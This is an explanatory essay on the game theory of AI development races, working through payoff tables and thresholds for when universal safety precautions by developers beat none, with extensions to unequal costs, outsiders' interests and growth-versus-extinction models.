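# When Universal Safety Precautions Are Collectively Optimal in an AI Race

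## The question and the terms it uses

An AI race is a competition between developers, whether companies or states, to be first with a very capable AI system or to stay ahead of others who are building one. Safety precautions, such as testing a system, delaying its release until it passes and dropping projects that fail, take money and time, so a rival that skips them may build the system first. Each developer chooses whether to take precautions, and how well either choice turns out depends on what the others do. The questions are whether the developers as a group do better when all of them take precautions than when none does, and whether they would take precautions if each decided for itself.

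*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead. One obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh, is that a firm that would like to slow down may not dare to, for fear that a competitor would keep going at full speed. Whether that fear is justified depends on the payoffs, and we can check it using a few terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

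### Four outcomes in one table

Two developers choose at the same time whether to take precautions, neither knowing what the other will do. The outcome is all-safe if both take precautions and none-safe if neither does. In the other two possible outcomes, only one developer takes precautions. The table below shows what each developer earns in a single round, with developer 1's earnings first in each cell. The numbers come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play an idealised AI race.

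| | Developer 2 takes precautions | Developer 2 skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 takes precautions | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Developer 1 skips them | 2.4, 0.6 | 2.0, 2.0 |

Each number is a *payoff*, a measure of what an outcome is worth to that developer. Here the payoff is income, though it could include anything the developer cares about. When the outcome depends on chance, the payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

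A *best reply* is the choice that gives a developer the highest payoff, given its rival's choice. If developer 2 takes precautions, developer 1 gets 1.0 by taking them too and 2.4 by skipping them. If developer 2 skips them, developer 1 gets 0.6 by taking them and 2.0 by skipping them. Skipping is therefore a *dominant choice*, meaning that it is the best reply whatever the rival does. An *equilibrium* is an outcome in which no developer gains by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this table is none-safe.

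A developer has a dominant choice if that choice is best whatever its rival does. Otherwise, its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the game can have several equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range of risk in which full-speed racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, even though both firms would prefer restraint.

The difference also affects what counts as a collective action problem. An older definition, which the philosopher Jon Elster drew from the economist Thomas Schelling, requires that everyone does better if all cooperate, but that each gains by not cooperating whatever the others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, loosen the second condition, requiring only that each gains by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do. Their definition covers more races, and it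 allows for the possibility of solving the problem by changing expectations alone.

### What goes into the payoffs

The single-round payoffs depend on three quantities. The *running benefit* (b) is the market income that developers share in each round. The *precaution cost* (c) is what a careful developer pays per round, and the *speed factor* (s) is how many times as fast a careless developer moves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers share the income in proportion to their speed. If b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, two careful developers get 2 each and pay 1, which leaves each with 1.0. When only one is careful, it gets 4/2.5 = 1.6 and pays 1, which leaves 0.6, while its rival gets 2.4. Two careless developers split the income and pay nothing, so each keeps 2.0 (own arithmetic).

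The payoffs so far leave out the danger of skipping precautions, so precautions look like pure waste, and none-safe gives everybody twice the payoff of all-safe. *Humans Are More Diverse* counts that danger only over the race as a whole, as a risk that builds up with each round played without precautions.

The *disaster probability* (p) is the chance that a developer who always skips precautions loses everything. Han and colleagues make the risk proportional to how often a developer skips precautions, so one that skips them in half its rounds faces a risk of p/2. In their basic model, only the careless developer bears the loss. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts defend this assumption in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, an earlier sketch of the same approach, by arguing that the risk in an AI race is more individual than in climate change, where failure hits everyone. The assumption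 is disputable for the worst disasters, and other authors drop it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends the profits of both firms.

The last term is the *prize* (B), which goes to the developer who finishes first and is split in a tie. Its size is very uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and see the market and its rules more clearly. They add that AI development may have no finishing line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. If finishing first is worth little, developers gain little from speed and have less reason to skip precautions.

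### Three questions that are easy to run together

Including the prize and the risk changes the table considerably. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds with the payoffs above, the developer who gets furthest wins a prize of 100, and p is 0.4. If both developers are careful, each earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. If both are careless, each would earn 18 plus 50 but has only a 60% chance of keeping it, so the average is about 41. If only one is careless, it would earn 21.6 plus the whole prize, which averages about 73 after accounting for the risk. Its careful rival earns about 5 and gets no prize even if disaster strikes the winner.

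| | Developer 2 takes precautions | Developer 2 skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 takes precautions | 59, 59 | 5, 73 |
| Developer 1 skips them | 73, 5 | 41, 41 |

*Average payoffs over the whole race at p = 0.4, rounded (own arithmetic).*

**Is all-safe better than none-safe?** Here it is, for both developers, by 59 to 41.

All-safe, where both sides take precautions, is not an equilibrium. Against a careful rival, skipping precautions yields a payoff of 73 and taking them yields 59. Skipping also yields more against a careless rival, so it is the dominant strategy and both sides end up with 41. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes the same problem for two countries, in which neither can change its strategy alone without losing out, though both would gain if they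 changed together.

Whether all-safe is collectively better does not determine whether it is an equilibrium, or vice versa. If p rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, each developer gets only 27 under none-safe, so all-safe's collective advantage grows. All-safe also becomes an equilibrium, because a lone careless developer averages only 49, less than the 59 it would get by staying careful. None-safe is still an equilibrium too, because a lone careful developer would get 5 instead of 27. If p instead falls to 0.1, none-safe gives each developer 61, slightly more than all-safe, so universal precautions are no longer worthwhile by the developers' own reckoning.

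A post on the web forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, draws the same distinction with nuclear weapons. In its first example, two states decide whether to build them. A weapon costs 1, and a state that has one alone can take 2 from the other. Both states prefer that nobody builds, yet each gains by building. In the second example, the states decide whether to use their weapons, and each can still hit back after an attack. A state that expects the other to hold fire gets –2 by striking and 0 by holding fire, so it holds fire too. Mutual restraint is better for both states in both examples, but it is stable only in the second.

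**Is all-safe the best of all possible outcomes?** To be the best, all-safe must beat the mixed outcomes as well as none-safe. It does in the table above, where the pair earns 118 together under all-safe and 78 when just one is careful. But this isn't always true. Suppose each developer earns 3 under all-safe and 2 under none-safe, while in a mixed outcome the careless developer earns 7 and the careful one earns 1. All-safe still beats none-safe, but the mixed outcome produces a total of 8 instead of 6. If the careless developer could transfer part of its 7 to the careful one, both could be better off than under all-safe. Something similar can happen when developers adjust their speed over time. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under certain conditions, two firms can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by steady restraint.

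Much of the literature compares only two outcomes, one where every developer takes safety precautions and one where none does. When Han and colleagues call safe development the "preferred collective outcome", they mean that the first has a higher payoff than the second. This result is useful, but showing that universal precautions are optimal also requires comparing them with outcomes where only some developers take precautions.

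### Whose payoffs count

"Collectively" is also ambiguous. The usual measure is the average payoff of the developers in the race. Han and colleagues call this average "social welfare", although customers and bystanders have no payoffs in their model. Fudenberg and Koh likewise count only the profits of the two firms, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account.

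What is good for an industry can be bad for the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which leaves every company worse off and mostly benefits consumers; antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from ending such wars by agreement. Pollution, by contrast, harms the public. A race to cut safety could harm both the companies and the public if it pushes safety below both the level society needs and the level the companies would like. Anyone who claims this about a particular race has to show it, and cannot do so from a table of company profits.

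*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models N laboratories that share the danger from one another's research. Each laboratory counts only one Nth of the danger its own work adds, which has the same effect on its choice of speed as multiplying every private gain from going faster by N. Adding up the payoffs of all the laboratories accounts for the full danger to them. It still omits the danger to everyone else, and the benefits outsiders would get from having useful systems sooner, unless outsiders' payoffs are also included.

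"Collectively optimal" can also mean either that the average payoff is higher or that every developer gains. These coincide when developers are identical, because they all get the same payoff as one another in both all-safe and none-safe. Real developers differ, so the average can rise while some of them lose. Suppose all-safe gives a strong company 10 and a weak one 1, while none-safe gives them 4 and 3. All-safe raises the total from 7 to 11, but the weak company loses and has no reason to agree unless the strong one compensates it. Askell and colleagues use the term "collective action problem" only when both would gain, and treat cases where only the total rises as a matter for bargaining.

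### What counts as a precaution

The models also differ in what a careful developer does. In Han and his co-authors' work, it follows safety procedures and so develops more slowly and at greater cost, but it stays in the race and can still win. The two countries in the RAND study face nearly the same choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, so staying out of the race is not an option.

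Fudenberg and Koh treat precaution as a limit on speed. At every moment, a firm chooses a speed between zero and a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed rate below that maximum, and danger begins once the more advanced firm passes it. *Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means advancing no faster than the threshold. Neither has a direct cost in this model, but a pacing firm gives up profit growth and possibly its lead.

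The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses "precaution" in its most drastic sense, to mean not building a superintelligence at all.

These versions can give different answers for the same race. If careful developers still finish, universal precaution takes time and money, but someone still wins the prize. If precaution means not building, nobody wins it, so universal precaution is better only if avoiding disaster is worth more than everything the race would have brought. The LessWrong post finds mutual restraint better at any level of danger, but only because it assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, so an even contest has an average value of zero before counting the danger. According to a footnote in the post, if losing is less bad than that, both sides prefer building when the chance of disaster is low.

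Almost all of this work also treats precautions as either taken or not taken, though in practice safety work comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues make the same simplification, but note that it leaves out cases where a company neglects safety without ever deciding to, or where its rivals can't tell whether it is keeping an agreement.

### The order of the checks

The analysis of any given race starts by comparing all-safe with none-safe, then adds the mixed outcomes and the effects on people outside the race. The next questions are whether a developer would comply if its rivals did, which outcome the developers are likely to settle into, and what changes once they can watch one another over time. The answers then have to be considered in light of the evidence on how people and language models behave in such races, the best estimates for the race now under way, and the measures that could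 change its payoffs.

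## Comparing payoffs when all or none take precautions

Han and colleagues give a single formula for the *collective threshold*, the disaster probability above which developers earn more on average if all of them take precautions than if none does. Their model first appeared in a 2019 preprint. The version published in 2020 replaces "the race for AI supremacy" in the title with "an Idealised AI Race". Several later studies reuse the model's payoffs.

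### What each developer earns in a round

Two careful developers split the fixed running income b and each pay the precaution cost, so each earns

b/2 − c.

Two careless developers split the same income without that cost, but in each round, each of them has a probability d of detection. Customers then reject its product and it earns nothing that round, while its rival takes the whole market if it has escaped detection itself. A careless developer escapes with probability 1 − d. It then earns b/2 if its rival has escaped too, and b if its rival hasn't, which averages out to

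(1 − d)[(1 − d)b/2 + db] = (1 − d²)b/2.

The square appears because the pair loses the market's money only in rounds when both are detected, and that happens with probability d². If d is 0.5, three quarters of the market income still reaches one of them. (Anyone checking this against Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, should know that the square is missing from their payoff table, although they derive it correctly in the text below.)

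A detected developer still finishes on time and collects the full prize. Han and colleagues also work out a harsher version, in which a detected developer loses its income for that round and many later ones. This makes no difference when the prize dominates the payoff, but when running income dominates, it has the same effect as certain detection in every round.

Han and colleagues then divide the prize by the number of rounds it took to win. Two careful developers finish together after W rounds and get B/2 each, or B/(2W) per round. Two careless developers also finish together and split the prize, but they need only W/s rounds, so each averages sB/(2W) per round. Cimpeanu and colleagues explain the same step for a lone careless developer, which wins the whole prize in W/s rounds and so averages sB/W per round.

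Finally, a careless developer keeps its earnings only if it avoids disaster, which has a probability of 1 − p.

### The collective threshold

All-safe is better than none-safe when a careful developer's average exceeds a careless one's:

B/(2W) + b/2 − c > (1 − p)[sB/(2W) + (1 − d²)b/2].

Multiplying both sides by 2W and solving for p gives the collective threshold:

p > 1 − (B + 2W(b/2 − c)) / (sB + W(1 − d²)b).

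The fraction is what careful developers earn as a share of what careless ones would earn if no disaster happened. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000, the values that Han and colleagues use in most of their two-developer examples, and that the race lasts 100 rounds and nobody detects anything. A careful developer then earns 50 per round from the prize and 1 from the market, or 51 in total. A careless one earns 75 and 2, or 77 in total. Since 51 is 66% of 77, a 34% chance of losing everything is enough to cancel the careless developers' advantage (own arithmetic).

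### When the prize dominates

If the prize is worth far more per round than the market income, the terms containing b and c hardly affect the result. What remains is 1 − B/(sB), so all-safe is better when

p > 1 − 1/s.

Han and colleagues call this the early regime because the prize can be won soon. The threshold is one third if skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), one half if it doubles the developer's speed, and two thirds if it triples that speed.

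The cost of precautions barely matters here because it is small relative to the prize. In the 100-round example, precautions cost a careful developer 1 of the 52 it earns per round. Removing this cost would raise its average payoff from 51 to 52, and doubling it would lower the average to 50. The careful pair mainly gives up speed, since it takes 100 rounds to collect a prize that the careless pair collects in 67.

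### When running income dominates

In a very long race, the prize adds almost nothing to each round, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − d²)).

Without detection, this simplifies to 2c/b, the share of the market income that the two developers would spend on precautions. If precautions cost half of the market income, they are worthwhile only if they prevent a disaster that would otherwise be at least 50% likely.

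The formula no longer includes speed. A careless developer takes market share from a careful rival, but two careless developers are equally fast and split the market just as two careful ones do. They reach the prize sooner, but the prize is negligible in this case. This result assumes that market income, b, is fixed. If faster development also brought better products and a bigger market, speed would matter in a long race too. For example, if market income grew in proportion to speed, the threshold for the values above would be 0.67 instead of 0.50 (own arithmetic).

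Detection matters much more in a long race than in a short one. With d = 0.5, the long-race threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.33, while the threshold in the 100-round race changes by less than 0.01. Once d passes about 0.71, the long-race threshold is below zero, so all-safe has the higher payoff even if there is no danger (own arithmetic). This happens because detection lowers the none-safe payoff, while careful developers still earn b/2 − c. A regulator who wants to raise the developers' average payoff therefore gains nothing from detection unless developers change their behaviour.

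### Worked thresholds

The table below gives the threshold for four race lengths and three precaution costs, with b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. There is no detection, as in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a follow-up that uses the same payoffs without d.

| Race length (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Threshold if c = 0 | Threshold if c = 1 | Threshold if c = 2 |
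|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*Disaster probability above which all-safe pays two developers more than none-safe (own arithmetic).*

In the 100-round race, the threshold moves by only 0.03 when precautions go from being free to costing careful developers their entire market income. In the million-round race, the same change moves it from almost 0, where there is practically no reason to skip precautions, to almost 1, where skipping them is better unless disaster is nearly certain. Speed has a larger effect in the shorter race. Doubling s from 1.5 to 3, with c at 1, raises the threshold from 0.34 to 0.66 in the 100-round race but leaves it at 0.50 in the million-round race.

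When the prize dominates, someone assessing a real race therefore mainly needs to estimate how much faster developers go without precautions, and a careful audit of safety budgets would add little. When running income dominates, they mainly need to estimate the share of revenue that precautions use up and the chance of detection.

The labels "short" and "long" can mislead, because only the prize per round relative to b matters. A race of 10,000 rounds for a prize of 1,000,000 has the same threshold as one of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. So a race that takes decades can count as short if the prize is big enough.

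The threshold rises with the length of the race in the c = 1 column, but it can stay constant or fall for other values of s. It is always an average of the two limits, weighted by what a careless pair would earn from the prize and from the market. With s = 1.5 and c = 1, the limits are 0.33 and 0.50, so longer races have higher thresholds. If s were 2, both limits would be 0.50 and the length would make no difference. If s were 3, the threshold would fall from 0.67 towards 0.50 as the race got longer (own arithmetic).

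### More than two developers

With N developers, each careful one earns b/N − c per round under all-safe. Under none-safe, each careless one earns (1 − d)b/N. Here Han and colleagues use 1 − d instead of 1 − d² because, to keep the calculation simple, they assume that an investigation exposes either all the careless developers or none of them. All-safe is better when

p > 1 − (B + W(b − Nc)) / (sB + W(1 − d)b).

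When the prize dominates, the threshold again becomes 1 − 1/s, however many developers there are. A larger group splits the prize into more parts, but it does so whether all or none of its members take precautions. With five developers and the values used above, the threshold in the 100-round race is 0.36, compared with 0.34 for two (own arithmetic).

When running income dominates, the threshold is 1 − (b − Nc)/((1 − d)b), or Nc/b without detection. With b = 4 and c = 1, it is 0.50 for two developers, 0.75 for three and 1 for four. A probability cannot exceed 1, so all-safe can be better only if income from the market, b, is greater than the total cost of everyone's precautions, Nc. Han and colleagues raise b to 6 in their long-race examples with larger groups, so the threshold for five developers is 0.83.

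This condition follows from the assumption that every entrant pays the full precaution cost while the market stays the same size. It would be easier to meet if new entrants brought in new customers, or if developers could share safety research instead of each paying for their own. *Humans Are More Diverse* keeps b at 4 and c at 1 for groups of two to five, so after paying for precautions, four careful players each break even per round and five each lose 0.2. In groups of four or five, only the prize can make precautions worthwhile.

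When the prize dominates, the number of developers makes no difference in the formula, but having more of them would strengthen the case for universal precautions if any careless developer could cause a disaster that ruined them all. In the formula, each careless developer loses everything with probability p, no matter how many of its rivals are also careless. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that spread to careful rivals and find that the collective threshold stays the same, as expected, because neither all-safe nor none-safe has a careful developer competing with a careless one. If each careless developer could instead independently cause a disaster for everyone with probability p, two careless developers would both avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)², and the threshold for s = 1.5 would fall from 0.33 to 0.18. With five developers, it would be 0.08 (own arithmetic).

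### Averages per round or totals per race

The one-third threshold in the short race comes almost entirely from dividing the prize by the number of rounds. Two careless developers share the same prize as two careful ones but win it in two thirds of the time, so their payoff per round from the prize is 50% higher. If the prize can be won only once, this overstates their gain, because winning 10,000 sooner doesn't increase it to 15,000.

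We can instead compare what developers earn over the whole race. In the 100-round example, each developer gets 5,000 from the prize whether all are careful or all are careless. Careful developers also earn 100 each from the market, for a total of 5,100, while careless ones earn 133 each over their 67 rounds, for a total of 5,133. The careless developers' advantage is now less than 1%, so a disaster probability of less than 1% cancels it. In general, using totals multiplies the fraction in the threshold formula by s. The short-race limit falls from 1 − 1/s to zero, and the long-race limit with b = 4 and c = 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.25 (own arithmetic).

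Race totals, however, include market income for W rounds when developers are careful but only W/s rounds when they are careless, so a longer race counts as a benefit. If precautions were free, the careful pair in a very long race would earn about 50% more than the careless pair even if there were no danger. This makes sense only if market income ends with the race, for instance because the winning system makes all earlier products worthless. If the old products keep selling, it is fairer to compare earnings up to the same date. Both pairs then win the prize once and collect market income for W rounds.

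| Race length (W) | Average per round | Total per race | One prize, income up to the same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

*Collective thresholds under three ways of counting, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and d = 0 (own arithmetic).*

The method in the last column matches race totals when the prize dominates and Han and colleagues' method when running income dominates. So the objection to counting the prize per round is strong in short races, but weak in long ones if the market outlives the race.

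A more recent game from the same line of research already counts in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race whose length didn't depend on their speed. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins a single prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the same rules with a prize of 100. Going faster helps a player beat their rival, but two careless players don't get the prize any sooner than two careful ones.

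In the earlier nine-round example, which follows these rules, careful players average 59 each and careless players average 68 before accounting for the risk, so the collective threshold is 0.13. Han and colleagues' formula gives 0.37 for the same prize, payoffs and number of rounds. The experiment used maximum risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Both thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.6, so both methods give the same answer about which outcome is better for the pair in all three versions. They would give different answers at a risk of 0.25 (own arithmetic).

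Han and colleagues conclude that when the disaster probability p is below the collective threshold, making everyone follow precautions would lose some of the benefit of faster innovation. In the 100-round race, this conclusion applies to probabilities up to 0.34, but only up to 0.01 or 0.02 if the prize comes only once and is worth the same whenever it arrives. For probabilities in between, whether a safety rule helps or harms the developers depends on how we value finishing early.

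### Which count suits which prize

When the prize dominates, the choice between these methods depends on how much value the prize loses if precautions delay it. All-safe is better whenever the disaster probability is greater than the fraction of value lost. Dividing by rounds amounts to assuming that this fraction is 1 − 1/s, or one third when s is 1.5, while using race totals amounts to assuming that it is zero.

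Suppose careless developers need two years and careful ones need three. Han and colleagues' method then implies that waiting the extra year reduces the prize's value by a third. If the race takes four years without precautions and six with them, the implied loss is about 18% per year of delay. An investor who discounts future money at 10% a year would put the loss from a one-year delay at 9%, which would make the threshold 0.09 (own arithmetic).

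Some prizes can lose a third of their value when a developer finishes a year later. For example, if a product will be obsolete five years after the race begins, finishing in three years instead of two reduces the time the developer can sell it from three years to two. A lead that lasts for decades would lose a much smaller share of its value from the same delay.

The per-round average also fits prizes that developers can win repeatedly. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* points out that there are hundreds of AI races, with goals ranging from digital marketing to military hardware. A company that finishes one race early can start on the next. Over six years, careful developers could complete two three-year races while careless ones completed three two-year races. The careless developers would collect 50% more prizes, and it would be right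 to count this as a gain.

This reasoning applies less well to artificial general intelligence or to lasting supremacy, which a developer can win only once. Han and colleagues treat general intelligence as the goal of a single race, though they acknowledge that it would probably require combining the results of several races on different timescales. Developers might win many recurring prizes before a final one that ends the contest. The per-round average would then suit the recurring prizes, and a single payoff, minus any loss from delay, would suit the final one.

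Even for recurring prizes, the per-round average works only if a developer can recover from a disaster and enter the next race. Suppose a careful pair of developers completes ten races in the time a careless pair completes fifteen, and a disaster prevents the careless pair from entering any later races but lets them keep the prizes they have already won. If the probability of disaster is 0.1 per race, the careless pair wins about seven prizes on average, instead of the fifteen it would win without a disaster. The two pairs win the same number on average when the probability is about 0.05 per race (own arithmetic), far below the one third that applies when developers can always start again.

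## What partial compliance and the interests of outsiders change

The collective threshold leaves out pairs in which only one developer is careful. It also leaves out people outside the race, who may gain or lose far more than the developers do.

### One careful and one careless developer

In a very long race with no detection, the prize hardly matters and the developers live on market income. If only one is careful, it gets b/(s + 1) of that income and pays c. Its faster rival gets sb/(s + 1), but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Together they average

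b − c − psb/(s + 1).

Two careful developers together earn b − 2c, and two careless ones together earn (1 − p)b on average. A mixed pair, with one of each, earns more than two careful developers only if p is below c(s + 1)/(sb), and more than two careless ones only if p is above c(s + 1)/b. Because s is greater than 1, the first limit is lower than the second, so no value of p satisfies both conditions and the mixed pair is never the best of the three (own arithmetic).

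| Disaster probability (p) | All-safe | One careful, one careless | None-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 2.28 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.20 |

*Joint payoff per round in a very long race, with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and d = 0 (own arithmetic).*

Precautions protect the income of whoever takes them. The first developer to become careful pays c to protect the small market share that a slow firm keeps against a fast one, while the second pays the same c to protect the larger share. So if the first payment is worthwhile for the pair, the second must be too.

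The mixed pair is still not the best option when a disaster ruins both developers. The careful developer pays for precautions and can lose everything anyway through its rival's carelessness. If each careless developer independently causes such a disaster with probability p, the mixed pair beats all-safe only when c is greater than pb, and beats none-safe only when c is less than p(1 − p)b. These conditions can't both hold, because p(1 − p)b is never greater than pb (own arithmetic).

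A prize can make the joint payoff highest when only one of two developers takes precautions, at least if the prize is divided by the number of rounds, as Han and colleagues do. If the race lasts 2,500 rounds, the prize is 10,000, precautions cost only 0.25 and p is 0.2, the joint payoff per round is 7.5 under all-safe, 8.07 for the mixed pair and 8.0 under none-safe. One careless developer is enough to bring in the prize at the faster speed, so the other may as well take precautions to protect its market income. But the mixed pair's advantage over none-safe is less than 1%, and if the prize counts only once, all-safe is the best of the three (own arithmetic).

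### Developers with different costs

The result also depends on precautions costing both developers the same. A company with a large safety team may spend little on an extra round of testing, while a small rival has to hire people and build the tools first. Suppose precautions cost one developer 0.5 and the other 2, with b = 4, s = 1.5 and p = 0.6.

| Outcome | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer | Total |
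|---|---|---|---|
| All-safe | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Only the low-cost developer is careful | 1.10 | 0.96 | 2.06 |
| Only the high-cost developer is careful | 0.96 | −0.40 | 0.56 |
| None-safe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

*Average payoffs per round in a very long race with d = 0 (own arithmetic).*

Precautions can be worthwhile here even though all-safe yields less than none-safe (1.5 versus 1.6), because both developers do better than under none-safe if only the low-cost one takes precautions. That developer would prefer all-safe, which gives it 1.5 instead of 1.1, but its rival could pay it the 0.4 difference and still keep 0.56, whereas the rival gets nothing under all-safe.

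In general, the mixed pair is best when the low cost is below pb/(s + 1) and the high cost is above psb/(s + 1). With the values above, these limits are 0.96 and 1.44. One developer's cost must therefore be more than s times the other's, and p must be high enough to meet the first condition but low enough to meet the second. The example also assumes that the careful developer survives its rival's disaster. If each careless developer can ruin both, the mixed total falls to 1.1 and the none-safe total to 0.64, so all-safe is best again (own arithmetic).

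### Developers with different positions

Cimpeanu and colleagues study developers who differ in how many rivals they have. In their simulations, a developer races against each of its neighbours in a network and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more. Some networks give every developer the same number of neighbours, while others have a few hubs with very many neighbours and leave most developers with few.

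When all are equally connected, the developers often end up careless even though they would earn more if all of them were safe. In a short race with s = 1.5, this happens for disaster probabilities between about 0.33 and 0.78. Arranging the developers on a regular grid hardly changes this, but hubs reduce carelessness considerably, especially if a hub's neighbours are also connected to one another. This reduction nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, which suggests that hubs reduce carelessness because their total earnings are large and others copy them.

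A regulator could use this by persuading the hubs first. In a very long race among 1,000 developers, getting the single best-connected one to always take precautions is usually enough to make the whole population careful. That is a drawback when the danger is too low to justify precautions, because one cautious hub can then slow everybody down. These results are also hard to apply to a few leading AI companies that all compete with one another, which is closer to the fully connected case. And because the simulated developers all have the same costs and speed, we can't infer from the results whether a high-cost developer should be exempt.

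Exempting laggards makes most sense if only the most advanced system is dangerous. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' race model, the chance of disaster depends on how often the winning team skipped precautions, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger likewise depends on the more advanced firm. A laggard's precautions then cost money and prevent nothing, so it is best if the leader takes precautions and its rivals take none.

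An exemption for laggards works only while they stay behind, so it would have to end before they caught up. If a careless laggard starts from zero and moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful leader, it overtakes the leader before the finish unless the leader has already covered at least a third of the distance (own arithmetic).

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), an unfinished draft, works out how such a leader might behave. Two teams choose how intensively to use AI, and more intensive use increases both growth and danger. Only the winner's choice affects the outcome, and the loser receives a reduced share of the winner's consumption. A leader with a large enough head start can choose the level of risk that is best for society and still win. With a smaller head start, it takes just enough extra risk to stop the laggard from wanting to overtake.

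A wider gap therefore usually makes the race safer. The benefit is smaller if the laggard is also poorer, because extra consumption is worth more to poor people and they will risk more to get it. If the laggard is extremely poor, a wider gap can even make the race more dangerous. In Currie's second model, the teams spend separately on safety and capability, and the leader can deter the laggard with either. If the leader spends more on safety, the laggard has less to fear from losing and so less reason to race.

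### Adding people outside the race

Let V_S be the developers' joint payoff under all-safe, V_U their joint payoff under none-safe if no disaster happens, and H the harm that a disaster does to everyone else. None-safe is then worth (1 − p)V_U − pH on average, so all-safe is better for society when

p > (V_U − V_S)/(V_U + H).

If V_S is 100, V_U is 115 and outsiders lose nothing, the threshold is 0.13. If a disaster costs outsiders 1,150, ten times what the developers stand to earn, the threshold falls to about 0.012. At a disaster probability of 0.05, the developers would prefer none-safe, while society as a whole would be much better off with all-safe.

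Outsiders can also benefit from speed, for instance if a faster race brings them a new medicine sooner. Let G be what they gain under none-safe if no disaster happens. Adding G to V_U in both places gives the new threshold.

| Effect on outsiders | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Lose 1,150 in a disaster | 0.012 |
| Gain 115 from speed | 0.57 |
| Gain 115 from speed and lose 1,150 in a disaster | 0.09 |
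| Gain 1,000 under all-safe, or 1,115 under none-safe without a disaster | 0.11 |

*Disaster probability above which all-safe is better for society, with V_S = 100 and V_U = 115 (own arithmetic).*

In the third row, precautions make outsiders lose the whole benefit. In the last row, outsiders gain the same extra 115 from speed, but they also get most of the benefit under all-safe. The gamble now puts their 1,000 at risk, so the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.11. Any argument that speed benefits the public therefore depends crucially on whether speed lets people have AI sooner or lets them have it at all.

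Harm to outsiders also weakens the case for exempting high-cost developers. In the unequal-cost example, exempting one developer raised the pair's total by 0.56 per round but left a 0.6 probability of disaster. The exemption is good for society only if a disaster harms outsiders by less than 0.93 per round, which is under a quarter of the market income (own arithmetic).

### How much risk economists would accept for growth

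Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% growth is ten times the 1% risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio today is about six.

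The ratio rises as people get richer, because they care less about additional consumption and more about staying alive. How quickly it rises depends on their *risk aversion*. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Society should then use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, society shouldn't use AI at all in either case.

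Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the 1.9% only to 2.6%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. A lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a disaster, and this benefit doesn't lose value as people get richer.

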